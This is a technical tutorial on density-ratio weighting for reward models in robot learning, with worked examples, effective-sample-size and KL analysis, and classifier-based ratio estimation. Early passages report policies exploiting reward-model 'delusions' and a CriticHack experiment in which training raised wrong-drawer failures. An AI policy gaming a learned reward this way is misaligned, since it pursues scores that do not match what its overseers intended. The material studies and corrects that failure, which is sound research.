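# Estimating density ratios between expert-labeled states and states a learned policy visits

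## Labeled states, visited states and the ratio between them

A robot that learns to stack blocks by trial and error needs a score for what its cameras show. No sensor measures how well one block sits on another, so the score often comes from a reward model, a function trained on frames labeled by a human expert to predict the reward the expert would give a new frame. The reward model then scores the frames that the robot's policy (the rule by which it picks its actions) produces. Those frames can look quite different from the labeled ones. Density-ratio weighting corrects for this mismatch by weighting each label in training according to how often the policy visits such a state relative to how often it appears in the labeled data.

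Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) describe a system of this kind at DeepMind in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. An operator steers the arm through the task by remote control. Experts then give every frame of each recorded video a reward between 0 and 1 by drawing a curve alongside it, high where the task is nearly done and low where it is not. The reward model learns from these curves and scores all the other episodes in the archive, including new ones that the trained policies add. In early rounds the policies often exploited what the group calls "delusions", undesired behavior to which the reward model gave high rewards. To correct this, an annotator scored some of these episodes, and the group retrained the reward model and the policy. They typically repeated this cycle two or three times per task.

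*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) had already described the difficulty in general terms. A reward model should be accurate on states the agent has never reached, because its scores there determine whether the agent explores or avoids them. But learned models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to their training data, and the paper offers no principled solution. It recommends collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that the labels cover the states the agent is visiting. This works, but every round takes expert time. Weighting needs only the existing labels and unlabeled frames from the policy, which are easy to collect.

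The mismatch persists in newer systems. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and notes that large collections of remote-controlled robot data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few examples near the boundary between acceptable and failed behavior. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a learned reward may take arbitrary or misleading values on states outside its training data.

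Training can shift the states a policy visits toward those that the reward model overrates. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a simulated arm's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from the reward model Robometer. On the initial policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening a different drawer, which is close to chance. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from an initial 14.1%. On a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. The experiment compares a policy before and after training, not labeled frames with visited ones, but it is relevant to estimating the ratio between them because a ratio that fits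 one version of the policy goes out of date when the policy changes.

### The two distributions

The labeled distribution, q, is the distribution of states the expert labeled with rewards. It depends partly on which episodes researchers choose to have labeled. Cabi and colleagues, for instance, had experts label episodes from older tasks as well as demonstrations of the new one, to cover more of the state space.

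The visited distribution, p, is the distribution of the states the learned policy reaches when it runs. This needs a convention, because a single run passes through many states. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, average over time. If p_t is the distribution of the state at time step t, then

p(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · p_t(s),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early steps count for more. With γ = 0.99 the first 69 steps carry half the total. The alternative is to count every step alike, in which case p is the plain average of the p_t over a long run. Either choice is legitimate, but the sample of visited frames has to match it: under discounting, a frame from step t should enter the sample with probability proportional to γ^t. The frames of one episode also resemble one another. The robot in Cabi and colleagues' system acts ten times a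 second for 20 seconds, and 200 frames from one such run hold far less information about p than 200 frames from separate runs.

The density ratio, or importance weight, is

w(s) = p(s) / q(s).

A state with w(s) = 3 turns up three times as often under the policy as in the labeled data.

Weighting by this ratio addresses covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that assigns labels to them stays the same. *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (Farahani, Voghoei and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with concept shift, where the labeling rule itself changes and a correction requires new labels. When the inputs are camera frames, a change in the states visited can also change the labeling rule. For example, when the gripper hides the block, the gripper is usually holding it in demonstrations but is often empty in the policy's own runs. An expert who has watched the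 whole video gives these identical-looking frames different rewards, and no weight on the frame can correct that. The labeling rule can also vary between annotators. Cabi and colleagues found that theirs agreed well on which of two moments in an episode was better, but often not on the overall scale of the rewards. If one person labels the demonstrations and another would have labeled the failures more harshly, the labeling rule has shifted along with the states.

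### From one expected loss to the other

Let f be the reward model, y the expert's label and ℓ(f(s), y) the loss, a number that is larger the further the prediction is from the label. Write L(s) for the average loss at state s over the labels the expert might give there. Covariate shift means that L(s) is the same whether s comes from the labeled data or from a run of the policy. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on visited states. Multiplying and dividing by q(s) turns it into an average over labeled states, a step that Farahani and colleagues write out line by line:

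E_p[L(s)] = Σ_s p(s) · L(s)

= Σ_s q(s) · (p(s) / q(s)) · L(s)

= E_q[w(s) · L(s)].

For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. Given n labeled states, the average of w(s_i) · ℓ(f(s_i), y_i) estimates the loss on visited states without needing labels for those states. Training on the weighted loss means choosing f to make this average small.

The division by q(s) in the middle line requires overlap, meaning that every state the policy visits must have positive probability under the labeled distribution. Where q(s) is zero and p(s) is not, the ratio does not exist, and the state drops out of the average over labeled data without any sign of this in the weighted loss. Even with overlap, q(s) can be so small that w(s) is enormous, so many theoretical results assume a bounded ratio, where w(s) never exceeds some fixed number.

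### A worked example with three states

Suppose camera frames from the drawer task come in only three kinds. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the robot data, where most demonstrations succeed and a policy does other things.

| Frame shows | Labeled, q | Visited, p | Reward model's error rate | Weight, w = p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested drawer open | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
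| All drawers closed | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Wrong drawer open | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 12 |

The reward model's error rate on labeled frames is 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0495, about 5%. The same model's error rate on visited frames is 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.257, about 26%. A developer who tests the model on held-out labeled frames would measure an error rate of about 5%.

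Weighting the labeled frames gives the correct error. The wrong-drawer frames contribute 0.05 × 12 × 0.40 = 0.24, just as they do under p, and the three terms again add up to 0.257. If the expert had never labeled a wrong-drawer frame, overlap would fail and that term would vanish. The weighted error would then be 0.017, which is lower than the unweighted figure and about one fifteenth of the correct value.

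### How many labels the weighted set is worth

The correction has a price. Of 1,000 labels drawn from q, about 50 show the wrong drawer, and those 50 carry 600 of the 1,000 units of weight. A few mislabeled frames among them, or a chance count of 40 instead of 50, move the whole estimate. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one label has all the weight. Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 7,474, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 7,474, or about 134. For large n, it approaches n / E_q[w²].

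Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong. The idea is to compare variances to find how many states drawn directly from p would give an average as precise as the weighted one. That number depends on the quantity being averaged, but the formula uses only the weights, and Elvira and colleagues show that the approximations used to derive it are crude. In the drawer example the discrepancy is moderate. For the reward model's error rate, a weighted average that divides by the sum of the weights is about as precise as 100 labels drawn from p, rather than the 134 that the formula gives.

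The formula can be even more misleading with small samples. With only 20 labels, there is a 36% chance that none shows the wrong drawer. The weights are then all below 1 and fairly even, and a typical draw (13 frames with the requested drawer open, 7 with all drawers closed) has an effective sample size of about 12, whereas the large-sample value for 20 labels is under 3. A high effective sample size is therefore weak evidence that the weighting is safe. A low one is stronger evidence of a problem in cases like this one, although Elvira and colleagues also construct examples in which the formula gives too low a value.

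### How far apart the distributions are

A common measure of the distance between p and q is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log w(s) over visited states:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_s p(s) · log(p(s) / q(s)).

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and for the three kinds of drawer frame it is 1.27 nats. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and infinite when overlap fails. Swapping p and q generally changes its value. Volker, de Wolf and van Kesteren (2024), in *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data*, compare real records with artificial ones in the same direction, with the real data as p and the artificial data as the approximation q.

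KL divergence also limits the effective sample size. The average of w² over labeled states equals the average of w over visited states, which is at least e^KL by Jensen's inequality. So in large samples, the effective sample size is at most a fraction e^(−KL) of the number of labels. At 1.27 nats this limit is 28%, and the drawer example is below it at 13%.

Three discrete states are too few to show what happens in the tails of a distribution, where few labels fall. The simplest continuous case, and the running example from here on, has a state that is a single number x. Labeled states follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and visited states follow N(1,1). The policy has moved everything one unit to the right. Dividing one bell curve by the other leaves

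w(x) = exp(x − 1/2).

The weight is 0.61 at x = 0, passes 1 at x = 0.5, and reaches 12 at x = 3. It has no upper bound, even though the two distributions overlap everywhere. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats. The average of w² over labeled states is e, about 2.72, so the effective sample size is 1/e, or 37%, of the number of labels. The 31% of labels to the right of 0.5 carry 69% of the weight.

Elvira and colleagues tested the formula on this kind of shift, using two unit-variance normal distributions with means up to three units apart. The formula overstated the true value in every case, and the error grew with the distance between the means. Their task was to estimate the mean of x under p. For large samples and means one unit apart, n labels estimate it as accurately as n/(2e) samples from p, or about 18% of n, which is half of what the formula gives.

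### Computing the ratio or estimating it

Both examples computed the ratio from distributions specified in advance. Real cases vary in how much is known about p and q. Liu and colleagues use data from one policy to evaluate another. When both policies are available, we can compute the ratio of the probabilities they give to an action in a given state. The same is true of language models, which compute the probability of every response they generate. But the ratio of the state distributions depends on how the environment responds to actions, which is normally unknown.

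One way around this is to weight whole runs instead of single states. The unknown environment terms then cancel, and the weight of a run is the product of its action ratios. But the spread of this product grows very fast with the length of the run. If a single step has an effective sample size of 91%, so that the average squared ratio is 1.1, then over 200 independent steps the average squared weight is 1.1^200, or about 190 million, and almost every run would have negligible weight. Liu and colleagues call this the curse of horizon and address it by estimating the state ratio instead. For expert-labeled camera frames, the product usually can't be computed anyway, because the action probabilities of the person at the controls are not recorded. The ratio w must then be estimated from a sample of labeled frames and a sample of visited frames.

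The obvious procedure is to estimate p from the visited sample and q from the labeled sample, then divide. With three kinds of frame, this only requires counting, and it works. With real images, no frame occurs twice, so counts are useless and one has to fit a smooth density over thousands of pixel values. Volker and colleagues call density estimation one of the hardest tasks in statistical learning and point out that taking the ratio tends to magnify the errors of both estimates. In the drawer example, suppose an estimate of q is too low by 0.02. For frames with the requested drawer open, the weight barely changes, from 0.167 to 0.172. For wrong-drawer frames, on which the corrected loss mostly depends, it rises from 12 to 20.

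The same happens in the running example if one estimates the standard deviation of the labeled states as 0.9 instead of 1 and gets everything else right. The weight at x = 0 is then only about 10% too low, but the weight at x = 3 is about 32 instead of 12. *Density-Difference Estimation (2012)* explains that such two-stage estimates do badly because the first stage fits the densities without regard to the later division, so a small error in a density can become a large error in the ratio.

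Most methods therefore estimate w directly. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) traces the idea to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to avoid solving a harder problem as an intermediate step. Many pairs of densities have the same ratio, and estimating w does not require identifying which pair produced the data. For example, if labeled states followed N(−1.5,4) and visited states N(2.5,4), both with variance 4, the ratio would be exp(x − 1/2), the same as in the running example.

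## When reweighting labels can improve a reward model

Density-ratio weighting improves a reward model only when four conditions hold. The expert must apply the same labeling rule to labeled and visited states, and the distributions of those states must overlap. The reward model must be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters fits the expert's labels everywhere. The developer must also have a sample of the states that the current policy visits. If the labeling rule changes, the distributions don't overlap or the sample is out of date, the weighted loss estimates the wrong quantity. If the model is not misspecified, the weighted loss estimates the right quantity, but an unweighted fit has the same target and is usually more precise.

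### When the labeling rule changes

Let L_q(s) be the average loss at state s over the labels the expert gives in the labeled data, and L_p(s) the average over the labels the expert would give if the same state came up in the policy's own runs. The expected loss on visited states is then

E_p[L_p(s)] = E_q[w(s) · L_q(s)] + E_p[L_p(s) − L_q(s)].

Weighted training minimizes only the term that contains w. The other term is zero under the covariate shift assumption. If that assumption fails, the term can be large, and the existing labels carry no information about it.

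Suppose that, among the identical-looking frames in which the gripper hides the block, the gripper is holding the block in 90% of those from demonstrations but only 30% of those from the policy. The expert gives a reward of 1 if the gripper is holding the block and 0 if it isn't. A flexible reward model trained on squared error then predicts 0.9 for these frames, whatever their weight. The squared error on the labeled frames is 0.09, and the weighted loss gives the same estimate for visited frames, where the true error is 0.57. Predicting 0.3 would reduce the true error to 0.21, but the labels don't provide the information needed to find that value.

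Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) discuss the same problem for policies that copy an expert's actions in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They accept that an unobserved influence on the expert's choices leads to poor performance even with unlimited data. One remedy is to give the model more input, for example the last ten frames instead of one, so that it includes the moment of grasping. That can restore the same labeling rule for both sets of states, but it reduces overlap because a ten-frame clip is less likely than a single frame to have a close match in the labeled data.

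The rule can change even when the camera shows everything. An expert who has seen only successful demonstrations might give a half-open drawer 0.2, then give the same frame 0.5 after an hour of watching failures. A developer can check for this by having the expert score the same frames twice, once among demonstrations and once among the policy's runs.

Weighting by state and label together, p(s, y)/q(s, y), can correct for a changed rule. In the hidden-block example, if these frames are equally common in both distributions, those labeled 1 get a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and those labeled 0 get 0.7/0.1, or 7. The weighted average label is then 0.3, the correct value. But these weights depend on how the expert labels visited states. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) describes the usual procedure in classification, which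 estimates the weights from a very small validation set drawn from the test distribution. For a reward model, that would mean asking the expert to label some visited frames.

### No weight creates a missing label

A state missing from the labeled data contributes nothing to the weighted loss, but the reward model still scores it by extrapolating from the frames it was trained on. Weighting changes the extrapolation by changing which labeled frames the model fits most closely, but there is no label for checking whether the new score is better. The remedy is to collect new labels, as Cabi and colleagues did.

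A sample can miss a state even when the distributions overlap, as with the 20 labels in the drawer example, and more labels do not always prevent this. Suppose one type of failure makes up 10% of visited frames and 0.1% of the labeled distribution. The ratio is then 100, and 1,000 independently drawn labels still have a 37% chance of containing no such frame.

In the reverse case, where the labeled data contain states that the policy never visits, the correct weight for those states is zero, and the only loss is the effort spent labeling them.

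### Why a correct model needs no weights

The reason for requiring misspecification comes from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which analyzed how weighting affects a fitted model when the input distribution changes. If the model is correctly specified, an unweighted fit is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true parameters as the number of labels grows, so weighting only adds variance.

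The argument is short for squared error. Let r(s) be the expert's average label at s and σ² the variance of the labels around it. The average loss at s is

L(s) = (f(s) − r(s))² + σ².

If some parameter setting θ* makes f equal to r everywhere, it minimizes the loss at every state. It therefore also minimizes the average loss under q, p or any other mix of states, so there is nothing for weights to correct. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a version of this result for likelihoods, which also covers reward models trained on preference comparisons. At every input, the expected log-likelihood of the true parameters is at least as high as that of any other setting, because the difference is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

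Unnecessary weighting increases the error in the running example, where labeled states come from N(0,1) and visited states from N(1,1). Suppose the true reward and the reward model are both straight lines in x, and there are n noisy labels. In large samples, the unweighted fit has an expected squared error on visited states of 3σ²/n, not counting the noise in the labels themselves. The weighted fit has an expected squared error of 3eσ²/n, or about 8.2σ²/n. This is the same increase as discarding 63% of the labels would cause, which matches the effective sample size of 37%.

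Reweighting can help when the reward model is too simple to fit the expert's reward. Suppose x measures how far the arm ends up from a target at zero, and the expert's reward is −x². The demonstrations center on the target, while the policy overshoots by one unit on average. The best straight line on labeled states is the constant −1, because the reward falls equally on both sides of the target. Its mean squared error is 2 on labeled states and 7 on visited ones. The best straight line on visited states is −2x, which correctly lowers the score as the arm overshoots further. Weighting the labels by the density ratio leads to this line and reduces the error on visited states from 7 to 2.

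Reweighting reduces error on visited states by 5 points but raises it on labeled states from 2 to 7. The improvement also depends on having enough labels. Even without label noise, sampling variation with n labels adds about 177/n to the weighted fit's error on visited states in large samples, compared with about 26/n for the unweighted fit. This difference is negligible with 1,000 labels, but with 100 it cancels about 1.5 points of the improvement.

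### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues combine the conditions on overlap and misspecification in a theory of imitation learning. The labels are the expert's actions, which a policy learns to predict. Behavioral cloning fits the policy to these actions without weights. One wrong action can lead to a state missing from the expert's demonstrations, where the policy is more likely to go wrong again. With an error rate of ε, an episode of T steps has about Tε initial errors, and each can cause errors on up to T steps, so the worst case is about T²ε errors.

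Their bounds also use u, the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is 1. We write δ for the error of the estimated density ratio.

| Regime | Condition | Extra cost of plain imitation | Extra cost with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The policy class contains the expert's policy | Goes to zero with enough data | No remedy needed |
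| Goldilocks | Misspecified, and w never exceeds C | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | At most Tu(ε + δ) with weighting |
| Hard | Misspecified, and w is unbounded | Up to T²ε | At most uTε if the expert labels visited states |

With T = 200, C = 12, u = 1 and ε = 0.001, the Goldilocks bound is 2.4 disagreements per episode for plain imitation and 0.2 with weights from a perfectly known ratio. But ε is the error rate on the expert's states in the first bound, and the weighted error, which estimates the error on the learner's own states, in the second. A policy with an error of 0.001 on the expert's states can have a weighted error as high as 0.012, in which case the two bounds are equal. Weighting helps only to the extent that training finds a policy with a lower weighted error.

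Spencer and colleagues write the estimation error δ as the average difference between the estimated and true ratios, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Since w averages one over labeled states, setting every weight to one would count as a perfect estimate. The bound makes sense only if δ is an average absolute error.

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is a family of algorithms. Each round runs the current policy in a simulator and builds a training loss from the states it visits and the recorded demonstrations. The simplest version, ALICE-Cov, multiplies each demonstration's loss by the estimated density ratio. Another version, taken from an earlier algorithm, FAIL, trains the policy to reach the same distribution of next states as the expert. It doesn't require a bounded ratio, but it assumes that the learner can return to the expert's distribution in a single step. ALICE-Cov-FAIL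 combines the two by weighting a loss on next states. Its bound is T(ε + uδ), so the factor u disappears if the ratio is estimated perfectly.

The experiments do not test whether weighting helps. Spencer and colleagues ran plain imitation on seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task from experts they had trained by reinforcement learning. Plain imitation nearly matched the experts on most tasks. It scored 500 points on balancing a pole, the same as the expert, and 5,349 on a simulated walker, where the expert scored 5,496. The largest shortfall was on a four-legged robot called Ant, where it scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, and scores varied widely between runs. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and leave ALICE almost nothing to improve. They speculate that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime, but they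 do not test this.

Applying the theory to reward labels is an inference, because a reward model predicts scores and takes no actions. If the policy is fixed, the reward model's errors cannot lead the robot into new states, so there is no T² term, but the factor C still applies. If the average absolute error on labeled states is ε, the total error over an episode of T visited states is at most TCε. Weighted training directly targets the error on visited states, and it can do better than this bound when the model can become more accurate on some states by becoming less accurate on others.

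### Networks that fit every label

A large neural network may not face this trade-off, because it can fit every label in its training set, including the noise. Once every loss is zero, weighting the losses changes nothing. Many settings of the network's parameters fit the training data this well, and they can give quite different scores to new frames. Whether the loss weights matter then depends on which of these settings training reaches.

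In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested importance weighting by training convolutional networks on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They trained for 1,000 passes through the data, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, the effect had disappeared for most weight ratios. It also disappeared when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, because the networks fitted the wrong labels too.

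The effect of weighting depends on how the network is trained. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that with an L2 penalty, the size of the correction depends on the penalty's strength, which has no obvious connection to the density ratio. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, so they suggest subsampling as an alternative to weighting.

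Their networks trained for far longer than many reward models do. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning usually takes three or four passes through the data, but with the most extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Weights may therefore still affect a reward model that is fine-tuned for only a few passes.

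Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect fades. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which for a correctly classified example is close to exp(−m), where the margin m measures how firmly the model is on the right side. A weight w turns this into

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 is equivalent to reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. If the model can separate the classes perfectly, training raises all the margins without limit, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. Xu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights are. Their bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.

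When a linear classifier cannot separate the classes, the weights do affect the boundary it learns. This agrees with Shimodaira's result, since such a model must misclassify some examples. The weights also have an effect under early stopping or strong regularization, although Xu and colleagues caution that the resulting model may not generalize better. Their experiments are small, with two-dimensional data and a network of five hidden units.

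Numeric reward labels call for regression rather than classification, and the most relevant result for regression is that reweighting can leave the trained model unchanged. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies squared error; ERM is ordinary unweighted training. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable in this way fits all the labels, and training converges to it for any positive weights. In the paper's example, which uses six images of handwritten digits and a model of 784 parameters, weighted and unweighted training reach the same parameters.

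Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks and find that a weak L2 penalty isn't enough to make the weights matter. If the weighted network's training error falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted network by at most a constant times √ε. A penalty has to make the fit to the training labels noticeably worse before the weights can matter. These theorems assume fully connected networks much wider than usual, and training without early stopping. They concede that early stopping has helped on some easy tasks, but cite two large benchmark studies in which weighting and related methods still brought no significant improvement in realistic applications.

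In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue that importance weights lose their effect because of the logistic loss's exponential tail. They replace the logistic loss with one that falls off like 1/m^α for large margins m. A weighted loss of w/m^α is the same as an unweighted loss with the margin divided by w^(1/α). With α = 1, a weight of 256 makes a margin count for 1/256 of its size however long training goes on, so the weights keep their effect. They prove this for linear classifiers and find the same in networks trained past the point of fitting every example. On a cat-and-dog task with ten times as many cats, and on photographs of faces with uneven group sizes, the new loss raised test accuracy over weighted cross-entropy by up to 9%.

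The weights that worked best were more extreme than density ratios. In the group's theoretical setting, where one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, the low error requires a weight of about τ³ on the rarer class, whereas the density ratio is τ. In the experiments, raising the weights to the power 3/2 or 2 improved the results. These weights help by balancing the two classes' influence on training, rather than by making the weighted loss an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The remedy also applies only to classification. Squared error has no exponential tail, and Zhai and colleagues show that weighting it has no lasting effect in the models they study.

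Newer work has not settled the dispute. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of Byrd and Lipton's tests and found that an L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect only when the training classes were balanced. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a clear benefit from weights, because its method did worse without them. But that method learns from two unlabeled sets with different proportions of each class, which is very different from training on expert rewards.

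*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) is closer to the case of camera frames. Its method first learns a compact representation of the inputs, then estimates the density ratio and fits a weighted predictor in that representation. The method had the highest mean accuracy of four variants across six datasets. The paper's strongest theoretical comparison with weighting on the original inputs is for predictors with a fixed, finite number of parameters, so it doesn't contradict the results on networks that can fit all their training data.

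For reward models, the evidence favors weighting when the model is small, when training stops early or when a penalty keeps the model from fitting every label. This is an extrapolation, since most of the experiments weighted classes or groups, not individual states. These objections don't apply to evaluation, because the losses on held-out labels do not vanish, and weighting them still estimates the error on visited states. A developer can therefore train reward models with and without weights and compare their weighted held-out errors, as long as the density ratio is accurate.

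### A visited distribution that changes with the policy

A developer who can run the policy can easily collect visited states. But the purpose of the reward model is to train the policy further, and training changes p. In the overshooting example, weighting produced the reward model −2x. This model scores states to the left of the target higher than the target itself, so a policy trained on it moves left. Suppose the retrained policy visits N(−1,1). The mean squared errors are then as follows:

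| Reward model | Labeled, N(0,1) | Policy before retraining, N(1,1) | Policy after retraining, N(−1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, −1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted for the old policy, −2x | 7 | 2 | 34 |
| Weighted for both policies equally, −2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The weighted model was the best of the three before retraining and is by far the worst afterwards. Estimating the weights again for the new policy would give 2x, which would send the policy back to the right. Weighting for both policies together stops this cycle, but the resulting model scores every state the same, so it can't guide the policy. Adding an x² term to the model would solve the problem without any weights.

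Spencer and colleagues call the circular dependence a chicken-or-egg problem and offer two ways around it. The first is to train a separate policy for each time step. The states at step t depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which are already trained, so the target distribution stays fixed. This becomes impractical for long episodes. The second way is to keep the losses from every round and train each new policy on all of them, much like the bottom row of the table. With suitable losses, online learning theory guarantees that the average performance over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight.

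For a reward model, accuracy on the current policy's states is also not enough. Let r be the expert's reward, f the reward model, p the distribution visited by the policy that maximizes the predicted reward, and p* the distribution visited by the policy that is really best. Over T steps, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most

T · E_p*[|f(s) − r(s)|] + T · E_p[|f(s) − r(s)|].

The chosen policy has at least as high a predicted reward as the best policy, so if it earns less true reward, the model must have underrated the best policy or overrated the chosen one. Weighting toward p reduces the overrating but can make the underrating worse. If the best behavior resembles the demonstrations, this weighting discounts the labels that show what good behavior looks like.

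### Estimating the ratio without running the policy

Sometimes running a new policy is too slow or too dangerous. Liu and colleagues' method for estimating the state ratio then needs only logged transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. It relies on the fact that every visited state is either a starting state or the successor of another visited state. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the learned policy takes action a in state s, β(a|s) for the corresponding probability in the logged data, and s_0 for a starting state. For any function g of the state, the true ratio satisfies

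E_q[w(s) · g(s)] = (1 − γ) · E[g(s_0)] + γ · E_q[w(s) · (π(a|s) / β(a|s)) · g(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor. Both sides equal the average of g over visited states, and the logged data suffice to estimate them for any candidate w. The method looks for the w that keeps the largest gap between the two sides, over a broad class of functions g, as small as possible.

The formula uses the action probabilities β, which are unknown when a person controlled the robot. DualDICE (2019), an early estimator in the DICE family, avoids needing β by estimating a ratio for pairs of states and actions. The next action then comes from the learned policy, so β drops out of the equation. *Average-DICE* (2025) is simpler. It averages discounted products of action ratios over the logged visits to a state and fits the result by regression. It needs β, so it is better suited to data from earlier policies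 than to human demonstrations. All these methods still depend on overlap, because logged data contain no outcomes for actions that nobody tried.

Hishinuma and Senda (2021), in *Weighted Model Estimation for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use simulated states in place of the states the policy really visits. They learn a model of the environment from the logged data, run the policy in it, and use standard methods to estimate the ratio between the simulated future data and the logged data. They use these ratios as weights to refit the environment model, and justify this by showing that the weighted loss helps bound the error in evaluating the policy. The same weights could be applied to reward labels, but they would be based on the states the policy reaches in the simulation. If the learned environment wrongly lets the gripper pass through a drawer front, the weighting will emphasize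 labels for states the real robot never visits.

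## Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A developer can estimate the density ratio by training a classifier to distinguish a sample of labeled states from a sample of visited states. The more confidently the classifier assigns a state to the visited sample, the higher the state's ratio. The classifier only has to estimate the probability that a state came from the visited sample, so the developer doesn't need to estimate either density over camera images. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer proposed this method for correcting covariate shift in *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions* (2007) and developed it further in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2009).

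### From odds to weights

Mark each visited state 1 and each expert-labeled state 0. The marks record only which sample a state came from, and the expert's rewards play no part. With n labeled states and m visited ones in a single pool, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a state s from the pool is a visited one:

D(s) = m · p(s) / (m · p(s) + n · q(s)).

The probability that it is a labeled one, 1 − D(s), has the same denominator, which cancels when we take the odds:

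D(s) / (1 − D(s)) = (m/n) · p(s)/q(s),

and therefore

w(s) = (n/m) · D(s) / (1 − D(s)).

This is still a standard method. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), for instance, uses it with a random forest classifier to adapt anomaly detection to a shift in the inputs.

The factor n/m matters when the two samples differ in size. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labeled frames and 50,000 visited frames from the drawer task, in the proportions used earlier. A perfect classifier then gives these values:

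| Frame shows | Labeled frames | Visited frames | D | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested drawer open | 600 | 5,000 | 0.893 | 8.3 | 0.17 |
| All drawers closed | 350 | 15,000 | 0.977 | 43 | 0.86 |
| Wrong drawer open | 50 | 30,000 | 0.998 | 600 | 12 |

Without the factor, every weight is 50 times too large. Scaling all the weights equally does not change which reward model minimizes the weighted loss, so the mistake can go unnoticed in training. But the estimated error rate on visited states would be 12.9 instead of 0.257, and any penalty on the reward model's parameters would count for one fiftieth as much relative to the loss.

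The opposite mistake is to correct for the sample sizes twice. Many libraries can balance the classes by giving the rarer one more weight in the classifier's loss. The odds then already equal w, so multiplying by n/m makes every weight 50 times too small. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) avoids this by building the sample sizes into the loss. The network outputs an estimate of log w(s), and the loss adds the constant log(m/n), here 3.9, to get the classifier's log odds.

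More visited frames do not make up for a shortage of labeled ones. The number of wrong-drawer frames among 1,000 labels has a standard deviation of about 7, so their estimated weight typically falls between 10.5 and 14, even with unlimited data from the policy. More frames from q would help, even without rewards. If the expert labeled a random subset of a larger archive of demonstrations, the rest of the archive can also go into class 0, and n then counts the whole archive.

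### Why the logistic loss recovers the ratio

The formula needs the true probability D(s), and a classifier only produces an estimate. The logistic loss is −log D(s) for a visited state and −log(1 − D(s)) for a labeled one. If a = m/(n + m) is the share of visited states in the pool, the expected loss is

−Σ_s [a · p(s) · log D(s) + (1 − a) · q(s) · log(1 − D(s))].

Suppose the classifier can output any value at any state. Each term of the sum then has its own minimum, which we find by setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero:

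a · p(s) / D(s) = (1 − a) · q(s) / (1 − D(s)).

Rearranging gives D(s)/(1 − D(s)) = (m/n) · w(s), which is the odds from Bayes' rule. The second derivative is positive, so the minimum is unique.

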